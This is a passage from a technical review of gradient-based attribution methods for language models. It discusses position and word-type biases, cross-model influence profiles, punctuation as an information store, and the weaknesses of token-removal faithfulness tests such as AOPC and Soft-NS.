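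Without bias, the top token should fall equally often at each position and on each token type. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

| Dataset | Method | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Lexical bias, BERT | Lexical bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
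| "table", "the", full stop | Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| | Average of six | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| | Average of six | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different marks | Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| | Average of six | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient had the largest position bias of the six methods in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In ModernBERT, on full stops and commas, it mostly picked tokens near the start.

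Kamp and colleagues also report a trade-off between position bias and lexical bias. ModernBERT had the lower position bias in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had the lower lexical bias in 15 of 18. With only two models, this is weak evidence for a general trade-off.

They conclude that the bias comes from the methods and not from the classifiers, because no token in the data was more informative than any other. But a classifier that performs at chance still computes some function of its input. Pretraining, or fitting random labels, could have made that function more sensitive to the first token, in which case a high gradient there would be correct. The methods' disagreement about the same network shows only that they measure different things.

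Kamp and colleagues also ran two standard removal tests, which gave values near zero for every method, and they concluded that such tests can't detect this bias. But the values were bound to be near zero, because the tests measure the change in the probability of the correct label, and the labels were random. If removing a token raises the probability of label 1 by 0.2, this counts as +0.2 for about half the sequences and −0.2 for the rest, so the average is about zero even if the classifier depends heavily on that token. Averaging the absolute changes would have avoided the problem.

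Their second experiment used natural text with a real signal. The classifiers learned to distinguish texts of three causal sentences from texts of three non-causal ones, with each set of sentences presented in all six orders. Both scored above 0.98 on the F1 measure of accuracy. In BERT, the top-ranked token was somewhat too often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT had almost no position bias on non-causal texts (0.01 to 0.03), but its bias on causal texts ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, depending on the attribution method.

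### Content words and function words

Some results suggest that gradient methods tend to give high scores to function words. For example, words such as "and" often scored highest midway along the Integrated Gradients path. Kamp and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT picked determiners and punctuation as well as causal verbs.

Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) found the opposite result for the plain gradient in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*. They tested whether attributions could predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and also measured how the scores vary by part of speech. They slid a ten-word window through the stories and computed scores for the logit of the next word, using GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. One score was the length of the gradient (summing absolute values instead of squares),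 and the other was the length of the elementwise product of gradient and embedding.

In all three models, interjections scored highest on average and adpositions, such as "of" and "in", scored lowest. Nouns, proper nouns and adjectives covered a wide range in between. Function words clustered near the bottom, and adverbs and numerals scored nearly as low.

This doesn't establish that the scores follow meaning, since an interjection such as "oh" carries little of a story's content. Rahimi and colleagues also added up the scores of a word's tokens. Common function words usually consist of one token, but a rare noun may consist of three, so it can score three times as high even if each of its tokens scores no higher than a function word. Reporting the average per token alongside the sum would show how much of the gap comes from token count.

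Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, reached a different conclusion with longer contexts. They studied next-word prediction on a chapter of *Harry Potter* in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, mainly with Integrated Gradients. The top-ranked words accounted for a larger share of the chapter's syntactic labels than of its semantic ones. The syntactic labels were parts of speech and grammatical relations, which nouns have too, so this result doesn't imply a preference for function words.

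| Study | Models and task | Method | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2 1B, next word | Gradients midway along the Integrated Gradients path | Function words often highest |
| Kamp and colleagues | ModernBERT, detecting causal statements | Integrated Gradients | Causal verbs, topic words, determiners and punctuation |
| Rahimi and colleagues | GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, next word, ten words of context | Gradient length, gradient times input | Function words low, interjections highest |
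| Proietti and colleagues | Five small models, next word, up to 736 words of context | Mainly Integrated Gradients | Syntactic labels over semantic ones |

The claim that gradients favour function words is too broad. The evidence for it comes mostly from Integrated Gradients, and the one study of plain gradients in next-word prediction found the reverse in short contexts.

Word frequency complicates these comparisons, because function words are also the most frequent words. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) reports Integrated Gradients scores for models that predict how guilty a suspect will seem to readers. Both the scores and the proportion of readers who highlighted a word varied most for rare words. Some of this variation could be sampling noise, since averages over fewer occurrences vary more.

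### The two ends of the context

Rahimi and colleagues could separate a word's position from its identity because their sliding window put each word in all ten positions in turn. For each word, they found the positions that made up 60% of its total score, which were mostly the first and the last. The peak at the start was at least as high as the peak at the end in Phi-2 and Llama 2, and the two were about equal in GPT-2.

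Proietti and colleagues found that scores peaked at both ends of contexts hundreds of words long, in transformers and in a hybrid model that combines attention with another mechanism. For Mamba, which has no attention, Integrated Gradients showed only the peak at the end, but gradient times input and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) showed both. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the scores rose and fell repeatedly across the context. This pattern disappeared with SmoothGrad, with shorter contexts and on a second set of stories, so a single attribution map of that model could easily be misleading.

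**Recency.** The last token's embedding reaches the final hidden state along its own residual stream, without passing through attention. Maiorca and colleagues found that this token accounted for a median of 22% to 48% of a prediction's total dependence on the text, depending on the model. The influence of earlier tokens fell with distance as a power law with an exponent of about one half to two thirds, so a token 100 places back has roughly a tenth to a twentieth of the influence of a token one place back. Because there are many distant tokens, those more than 512 places back still accounted for between a fifth and a third of the total dependence. A heat map would show them as faint shading that is easy to overlook.

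**Paths through attention.** The causal mask gives early tokens more paths to the prediction. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, derive a bound on how sensitive the vector at position $d$ can be to the vector at position $s$ from $r$ layers earlier:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_d^{(L+r)}}{\partial h_s^{(L)}} \right\rVert \le C^r \Big[\prod_{\ell}(I + A^{(\ell)})\Big]_{ds}$$

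Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, $I$ stands for the residual stream and $C$ is a constant. The product adds up every path from $s$ to $d$, including those through the tokens in between.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and to everything before it. The last row of $I + A$ is then $(1/3,\, 1/3,\, 4/3)$. Multiplying the matrix by itself once per layer gives each token's share of the bound for the last position:

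| Layers | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 4 | 56% | 24% | 20% |

With two layers, the bound on sensitivity is already higher at both ends of the input than in the middle, even though the attention weights don't depend on the words. With four layers, the first token dominates. This is only a bound, and trained models don't spread their attention evenly, but the result shows that peaks at both ends can arise independently of the content.

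**Attention sinks.** A high Jacobian-based score for an attention sink can be correct even though heads read almost nothing from it, because the sink can control how much a head reads from other tokens. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0, and gives another token a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1, so the output is 0.2. By the earlier formula, the derivative with respect to the sink's attention score is $0.8 \times (0 - 0.2) = -0.16$. Raising that attention score by 0.1 therefore shifts weight away from the other token and lowers the output by about 0.016, or 8%.

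**Scores inside the model.** Position matters even more when the derivative is with respect to vectors in later layers. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses a measure called layer conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to hidden states:

$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{\ell,s,k}}\, \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,k}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

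The first factor is how sensitive the prediction is to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and the second is how fast that state changes along the path from an empty input to the real one.

Rahimi and colleagues applied this measure to ten-word windows. The scores in early layers differed by part of speech, but in the last layer the most recent word received almost all of the score. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at the last position, so the derivative for every other position is exactly zero. They acknowledge that this concentration may partly reflect the architecture rather than a learned preference for recent words.

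### Influence profiles that models share

Some tokens may matter for many predictions in a text, not just one. To measure this, Maiorca and colleagues defined the per-token marginal influence. Let $J_{s \to t}$ be the Jacobian of the logits at position $t$ with respect to the embedding of token $s$. Then

$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t \ge s} \lVert J_{s \to t} \rVert_F}{\sum_{s'} \sum_{t \ge s'} \lVert J_{s' \to t} \rVert_F}$$

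The values add up to 1 over the text. There is no target, so $j_s$ measures a token's influence on all the predictions from its position onward.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jacobian-based influence had a rank correlation of 0.635 with attention after removing the effect of position. The correlation was only 0.022 when attention on one document was compared with influence on another. Ignoring the size of each head's output lowered the same-document correlation to 0.534. Attention tracks the Jacobian because, if the attention weights stay fixed, a head's direct contribution to $J_{s \to t}$ is its attention weight times a fixed matrix. The correlation is imperfect partly because this leaves out paths through several layers and changes in the attention weights.

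Different models have similar profiles. Across 67 models and 850 documents, each model's attention profile correlated on average at 0.867 with the consensus of the other models. The full Jacobian took too much compute to estimate for many models, so for 16 of them Maiorca and colleagues used the length of the gradient of the actual next token's log-probability. These profiles had a correlation of 0.772 with the consensus, or 0.677 when the consensus left out the model's own family. The similarity doesn't require attention. The Jacobian profiles of four Mamba models, which don't use attention, had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with the attention consensus, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

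Their theorem explains why models that make similar predictions should have similar profiles. Suppose that two models' logits differ by at most $\delta$, both on the original text and after a small nudge to any one embedding. Suppose also that a nudge of length $r$ changes each Jacobian by at most $Mr$, so $M$ limits how sharply the model curves. A first-order forecast of the logits is then wrong by at most $Mr^2/2$. Comparing the two models' forecasts for a nudge in the direction of a unit vector $u$ gives

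$$r\,\lVert (J - J')u \rVert \le 2\delta + Mr^2$$

The $2\delta$ covers the gap between the models before and after the nudge, and $Mr^2$ covers the two forecast errors. Dividing by $r$ and choosing $r = \sqrt{2\delta/M}$, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives

$$\lVert (J - J')u \rVert \le 2\sqrt{2M\delta}$$

as long as the assumptions hold for nudges of that size. With $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the two models' responses per unit of nudge differ by at most 0.4.

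The smoothness assumption is essential. The earlier function $0.1\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.1 of zero, but its slope changes so quickly that $M$ is 1,000, which makes the bound 28, too large to be useful.

Two more assumptions extend the result to the profile $j$. Each prediction must depend by some minimum amount on the token at its own position, which keeps the denominator of $j$ away from zero. Influence must also fade with distance, so that small differences don't add up without limit over a long text.

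Maiorca and colleagues did not calculate the bound for real models, and the slow fading they measured could make it loose. The theorem also treats both models as functions of the same input vectors, while real models usually have separate embedding tables. Its main prediction, that models with closer logits have more similar influence profiles, held among 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer. The rank correlation between the logit gap and the profile similarity was −0.88.

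The theorem doesn't involve meaning, so two models that both relied on commas, or on the first word of each line, would satisfy it as well as two that followed the argument of the text. Models also have similar profiles on meaningless text. The Pythia models' attention profiles correlated with the consensus at 0.83 on average for real text, 0.72 after the words were shuffled and 0.60 for random tokens. The texts differed in length, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

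Punctuation doesn't explain the similarity. When Maiorca and colleagues left punctuation out of the comparison, the correlation with the consensus rose slightly, from 0.867 to 0.871. It was 0.873 when they also left out whitespace, and 0.865 when they compared only punctuation. The models still read the punctuation in each case, so these results don't show that the models can do without it.

Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the consensus attention profile from properties of each word in 550 documents of English prose, to find out what the profile encodes. They used five groups of properties: grammatical role, surface form (such as length and capitalisation), how predictable the word and its successor were, frequency, and position. Together, these predicted the consensus profile with a correlation of 0.52, while an average model's own profile correlated with it at 0.88. Grammatical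 role was the best single group of predictors. Frequency added little to the others, and position added nothing because they had already removed its effect.

They conclude that the profile does not align strongly with classical syntactic structure. None of the five groups measured meaning directly, so the unexplained part is not necessarily semantic. It could include repeated phrases, formatting or finer grammatical distinctions. The regression also used attention profiles instead of Jacobian ones.

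### Punctuation as a store of information

*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) excludes punctuation tokens before computing word importance, to make the totals more faithful. This is reasonable for choosing which words to alter, but it could hide the model's use of punctuation.

Razzhigaev and colleagues could reconstruct the preceding text best from determiners and punctuation. Removing all punctuation lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 39.8% to 39.1% on the academic questions and from 42.0% to 37.7% on the long passages. The larger drop on the long passages is consistent with punctuation helping to carry information over long distances.

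Chauhan and colleagues tested this more directly, with models they had trained to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They replaced the hidden state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked, "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the transplanted text rose from about 20% to about 60% with the swap at layer 4, then fell at later layers. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but hardly changed in Gemma.

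They also found that, in GPT-2's last five layers, accuracy stayed high when they set every hidden state to zero except the one at the question mark. But the question mark came at the end of the prompt, where a model like GPT-2 normally produces its answer. The result may therefore reflect the token's position more than the fact that it is punctuation.

A high score for a full stop can thus be correct. But storing information at a token's position doesn't necessarily raise the score of that token's embedding. Let $n$ and $c$ be numbers representing the embeddings of a noun and a comma. Suppose an early layer writes $h = n + 0.1c$ at the comma's position, and the output equals $h$. The output's derivative is 1 with respect to the comma's hidden state $h$, 1 with respect to the noun's embedding, and 0.1 with respect to the comma's embedding. The noun's embedding therefore scores higher than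 the comma's, even though the noun's information reaches the output through the comma's position.

This may be why prepositions are among the best tokens for reconstructing earlier text but had the lowest gradient scores in Rahimi and colleagues' study. The comma's own embedding scores high if it controls how much of the noun is stored. For instance, if $h = cn$, the derivative with respect to $c$ is $n$, so changing the comma's embedding changes how much the noun contributes to $h$.

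Computing the scores once for the embeddings and again for the hidden states at a middle layer can help distinguish these cases. If a comma scores low for the embeddings and high for the hidden states, its position probably holds information from other words.

### Adjusting for type and position

The following procedure separates the part of a token's score that is specific to a prediction from the part that is typical of the token's type and position. It combines parts of the methods above, but nobody has validated it as a whole.

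1. **Report special tokens separately.** List the scores of beginning-of-text markers and similar tokens on their own, and rank the remaining tokens without them. If the model has no such marker, treat the first ordinary token the same way.
2. **Remove the baseline from unrelated targets.** Divide each token's score by its average over many random word pairs, as in the earlier check against random targets. On a logarithmic scale, this is a subtraction.
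3. **Compare within class and position.** Compute the same ratios for a few hundred other texts. Then divide each token's ratio by the typical one for tokens of its class at a similar distance from the prediction.
4. **Move the text where possible.** If the order of some sentences doesn't matter, score every order, as Kamp and colleagues did. A high score that stays at the same position while the words move reflects the position.

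Here is an invented example:

| Token | Score | Average for unrelated targets | Ratio | Typical ratio | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| First comma | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second comma | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Last word | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last word has the highest raw score, but it would score just as high for almost any target. The two commas have the same raw score, but only the second stands out from other commas. Deleting all punctuation would have hidden this difference between the two commas.

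The adjustment can also remove real evidence. If a model always relies on the last word, that word can have an adjusted score of 1.0 and still be important, so the raw scores should appear next to the adjusted ones. Rare classes such as interjections may have too few examples for a reliable typical ratio. Combining them with a larger class is then better than adjusting by a noisy ratio.

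## Testing the scores by removing or replacing tokens

Each choice described so far can change the ranking of a text's tokens, and the heat maps don't show which ranking is faithful. Researchers usually test a ranking by removing the top-ranked tokens and running the model again. If the model relied on those tokens, its prediction should get much worse, but that wouldn't show whether it relied on their meaning.

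### The standard test

For one text and one attribution method, the test has five steps:

1. Rank the tokens by their scores.
2. Replace the embeddings of the top 5% with zero vectors. The positions stay in place, so the text keeps its length.
3. Run the model again and record the change in the target word's log-probability.
4. Do the same for the top 10% and the top 20%.
5. Combine the three changes into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

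Liu and colleagues use the trapezoidal rule for the last step. If $k_i$ is the fraction of tokens removed and $\Delta_i$ is the change in log-probability, then

$$\text{AOPC} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,(k_{i+1} - k_i)\,(\Delta_i + \Delta_{i+1})$$

Suppose the log-probability falls by 4, 8 and 12. The AOPC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05)(-4-8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10)(-8-12) = -0.3 - 1.0 = -1.3$$

A more negative value is better. Dividing by the width of the interval, 0.15, gives an average change of −8.7. In this average, the fall at 10% has a weight of one half, the fall at 20% one third and the fall at 5% one sixth. A method therefore gets little credit for putting the single most important token first.

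The division changes what a published AOPC means. The formula that Liu and colleagues print doesn't include it, although they describe their results as averages over the three fractions. If they used the formula as printed, an AOPC of −1.32 means an average fall of 8.8, which divides the target's probability by about 6,600. If −1.32 is a true average, the probability is divided by only 3.7. The methods rank in the same order either way.

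Many papers instead remove the tokens one by one until none are left. For a text $x$ with $N$ tokens and a model output $f$, they compute

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ tokens})\big]$$

so a drop now counts as positive. As in the tests of GIM, removing the highest-ranked tokens first gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), and removing the lowest-ranked first gives sufficiency (lower is better).

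The two measures can differ because tokens interact. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two duplicate tokens remains, and a third token is irrelevant. A correct ranking puts the irrelevant token last. Removing tokens one by one from the top of the ranking produces drops of 0, 1 and 1 from the original output, which average to a comprehensiveness of 0.67. Removing them from the bottom produces drops of 0, 0 and 1, for a sufficiency of 0.33. If the output needs both tokens instead, the same ranking has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.67.

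A removal test should also measure the quantity that the attribution explains. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, computed Integrated Gradients scores for both the logit and the log-probability of each generated token. Across 120 questions, the two rankings of the prompt tokens had an average correlation of only 0.57. A ranking that is accurate for the logit can therefore do badly in a test that measures the log-probability. By the same reasoning, Nguyen argues that a test of which prompt tokens led to an answer should change the prompt and then score the original answer, without letting the model write a new one.

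Integrated Gradients beat random orderings on 91% of the targets in his removal test and on 78% in an insertion test, which starts from an emptied text and restores the highest-scoring tokens first. Success in the two tests correlated only weakly (−0.26 and −0.22) with how far the scores' sum was from the change in output. A ranking can therefore be useful even if the scores don't add up to that change.

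### Results for the Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues tested their methods on six models, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the target is the last word of a story passage of at least 50 words. In IWSLT2017, it is the last word of an English translation that follows the German original. The table shows the AOPC with zeroed embeddings. The standard errors are about 0.01 to 0.02.

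| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated Gradients | Input times gradient | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, IWSLT | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, IWSLT | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
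| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, IWSLT | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
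| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Every gradient method is far better than random, and most differences among them are small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, input times gradient achieves 96% of Fisher Scope's improvement over random removal.

Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the best other method, passage by passage, for each combination of model and dataset. The Scope was significantly better in 10 of the 12 cases, by 0.03 to 0.16. The two exceptions were both on translation, where the comparison was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Integrated Gradients was clearly better for Gemma-3 4B, by 0.145.

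They chose which methods to compare using the same passages they then used to test significance, and they took the best of three Scopes but the best of only two gradient baselines. If all five methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of three would beat the best of two by about 0.28 standard errors on average, or roughly 0.003 here. The p-values are probably a little too small, but this bias is much smaller than the reported gaps. Fisher Scope alone also had a better average than both baselines in 11 of the 12 cases. Choosing the methods on half of the passages and testing them on the other half would remove the problem.

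### Zeroed embeddings or padding

To check whether the off-distribution zeros affected the results, Liu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with padding tokens, which normally fill unused positions when a program processes texts of different lengths. For Gemma-3, the choice changed the results a great deal:

| Method | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT: zeros | Padding | Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA: zeros | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
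| Random | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.34 | −0.42 | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| Input times gradient | −1.17 | −0.43 | −1.56 | −0.80 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 | −1.64 | −0.80 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 | −1.66 | −0.81 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 | −1.67 | −0.80 |

On translation with Gemma-3 4B, Temperature Scope ranked last of the five gradient methods when tokens were replaced with zeros and first when they were replaced with padding. On LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, Integrated Gradients was far behind the other methods with zeros. With padding it tied for first, but only 0.01 separated the methods.

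With the 4B model on translation, Integrated Gradients does best when the test uses zeros, as one might expect from a method whose path starts at zero embeddings. This does not hold for the 1B model.

Replacing randomly chosen tokens with padding gave an AOPC of −0.63 in the 1B model, more than three quarters of what the best methods achieved. The padding tokens probably do most of the damage wherever they appear, so the test is a weak measure of which original tokens mattered.

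Liu and colleagues conclude that their main result is robust because one of the Scopes had the best or tied-best average in all 12 cases with padding. This conclusion seems fair for LLaMA and Qwen. With Qwen2.5 3B on LAMBADA, Temperature Scope's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.16 to 0.43. For Gemma, though, the top-scoring Scope sometimes changes with the filler, and some of the leads are tiny.

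Padding isn't a neutral filler either. Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, so putting it mid-passage could make the model treat what follows as a new document. Other papers fill the gaps with spaces, as in *DMDIntel* (2026) and the tests of GIM, so their results aren't directly comparable with results for zeros. If a ranking of methods changes with the filler, it doesn't depend on the methods alone, so it is best to try at least two fillers and report results for random removal with each.

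### Why ignoring the target costs so little

The test measures the log-probability of the correct word, but Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope don't use that word. Fisher Scope still beat Semantic Scope, which does use it, in all 12 cases with zeroed embeddings. One possible explanation is the strong shared output direction described earlier. Two other possible explanations involve the design of the test.

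First, the benchmark has no method that explains the log-probability. Semantic Scope, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients all explain the correct word's logit, which leaves out the competing words. Fisher Scope, like the log-probability, depends on the differences between likely words, so it partly reflects the target when the correct word is one of them. The obvious missing comparison is the gradient of the correct word's log-probability, which also takes one backward pass. If that gradient did better than Fisher Scope, the result would be much less surprising.

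The second explanation is that removal breaks the model so badly that the choice of target hardly matters. Suppose LLaMA-3.2 1B gives the correct word a probability of 20%. By the printed formula, the average fall of 8.8 lowers this to about 0.003%. LLaMA's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would give each one 0.0008%. The model has therefore lost nearly all the information that pointed to the correct word, and any method that finds the tokens the model needs to work properly will do well.

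The beginning-of-text marker is an extreme example, since removing it broke one of Barbero and colleagues' small models. If a benchmark allows the marker to be removed, a method can score much higher by ranking it first for every text.

Measuring the change in the difference between two answers' log-probabilities would help distinguish general damage from the loss of particular evidence. Suppose that removing one token lowers the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" by 9 each, and removing another lowers "Paris" by 3 and leaves "Rome" unchanged. The standard test ranks the first token higher. A test on the difference ranks the second higher, because only that token supported "Paris" over "Rome". A method that ignores the target should do worse on this test.

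### Replacing tokens with plausible text

One response to the validity problem is to replace the removed tokens with plausible words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model, the editor, to do this. They masked the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranked highest and had the editor fill the gaps to change the label, for example from positive to negative. If the label didn't flip, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. The more faithful the ranking, the fewer tokens the editor should have to replace to flip the label.

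They first checked whether the edited texts looked normal to the model under test. They counted a text as off-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of a sample of original sentences. These are the results for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B on movie-review sentences, with tokens ranked by gradient length:

| Replacement | Share of texts off-distribution |
|---|---|
| Words from one of three editors | 1.4% to 8.3% |
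| Deleting the tokens | 19.9% |
| Hiding them from attention | 80.9% |
| A mask token | 94.8% |
| An unknown-word token | 97.5% |

For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, almost no text counted as off-distribution, even with mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as resilience to corrupted input. It could also mean that after fine-tuning for classification, the model's likelihoods are no longer a good measure of whether a text is normal, so the check wouldn't work for that model.

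With the smallest editor and the fine-tuned model, flipping the label required changing an average of 33.4% of the tokens when they were ranked by gradient length, 40.5% by input times gradient, 45.7% by Integrated Gradients and 44.6% at random. With the instruction-tuned model, the advantage of gradient length over random rankings shrank to about three percentage points, and no method consistently beat random rankings on classifying news by topic. These averages count every failure to flip the label as 50%, so they understate the differences between methods.

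The edited text is more natural, but the editor also adds new evidence. For example, if the editor may change only "plot" in "The plot is thin but the acting is good", it could replace it with "disaster" and perhaps flip the label without touching "good". A ranking can then score well by picking places where the editor can insert strong words, even if the model didn't rely on the original words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge the related risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model under test. Having the editor fill the same gaps without asking for a particular label would show how much of the effect comes from losing the original words.

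Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They average over everything the token could have been, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If $r$ is the response and $x_{-t}$ is the prompt without token $t$, the score is

$$A_t = \log \frac{P(r \mid x)}{\sum_w P(w \mid x_{-t})\, P(r \mid x_{-t}, w)}$$

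where $w$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 after a prompt with "France" in it. Given the other words, the model expects "France" in that slot with probability 0.2 and some other country with probability 0.8, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.001 after any other country. The average in the denominator is about 0.18, and the score is $\log(0.90/0.18) \approx 1.6$.

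The calculation uses no zeros or padding and gives implausible words little weight. But if the rest of the prompt makes "France" 99% certain, the score drops to about 0.01, even though replacing "France" would still change the answer. So a token can score low because it is irrelevant or just because it is easy to guess. The full average also needs a run of the model for every word in the vocabulary at every position, which is a lot of computation for a routine test.

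### Soft removal with matched retention

Another approach removes tokens at random, with probabilities set by their scores. Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed two such measures in 2024, called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. The scores $s_i$ first have to lie between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, each embedding survives with probability $s_i$ and otherwise becomes zero. For Soft-NC, it survives with probability $1 - s_i$, so the high-scoring tokens tend to disappear. Both compare the new prediction $p'$ with the original $p$ by the Hellinger distance,

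$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that don't overlap. If $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

They correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but higher is better for both.

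*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a serious flaw in these measures. A method with larger scores keeps more words in the Soft-NS test, so it does better regardless of which words it scores highest. On movie reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, well above the gradient methods' 0.086 to 0.089.

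Their corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen for each method so that the average becomes a set value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04 average 0.285. Taking their square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.45. The order of the tokens doesn't change, but the test now keeps more of them. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

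With the correction, random scores dropped to last place on π-Soft-NS for the movie reviews, as intended. The results on π-Soft-NC were less favourable to gradients. Averaged over five datasets, the plain gradient beat random scores with Llama, 0.878 to 0.779, but lost to them with Mistral 7B, 0.490 to 0.499. On short review sentences, it lost with both models. Across methods, the advantage over random scores appeared mainly when $\pi$ was above about 0.5.

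Huang and Chan also introduce a new attribution method, Grad-ELLM. In a chosen layer, it multiplies the vector that attention reads from each token by the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention output, and weights the result by how well the token's key matches the query. It then discards negative values and combines several layers:

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \frac{\partial z_{\text{target}}}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\, v_{i,c}\Big)$$

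Here $o$ is the attention output, $v_i$ is the vector read from token $i$, $c$ indexes their coordinates, and $\lambda_i$ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC with both models, but its lead with Llama came from one dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It scored 2.40 on BoolQ, while nearly all the scores on the other datasets were below 0.82. Without BoolQ, it would average 0.55, slightly below raw attention weights at 0.57. With Mistral, it led by only 0.003. Grad-ELLM also had its number of layers tuned for each model and dataset with the same measures, while the other methods didn't get similar tuning.

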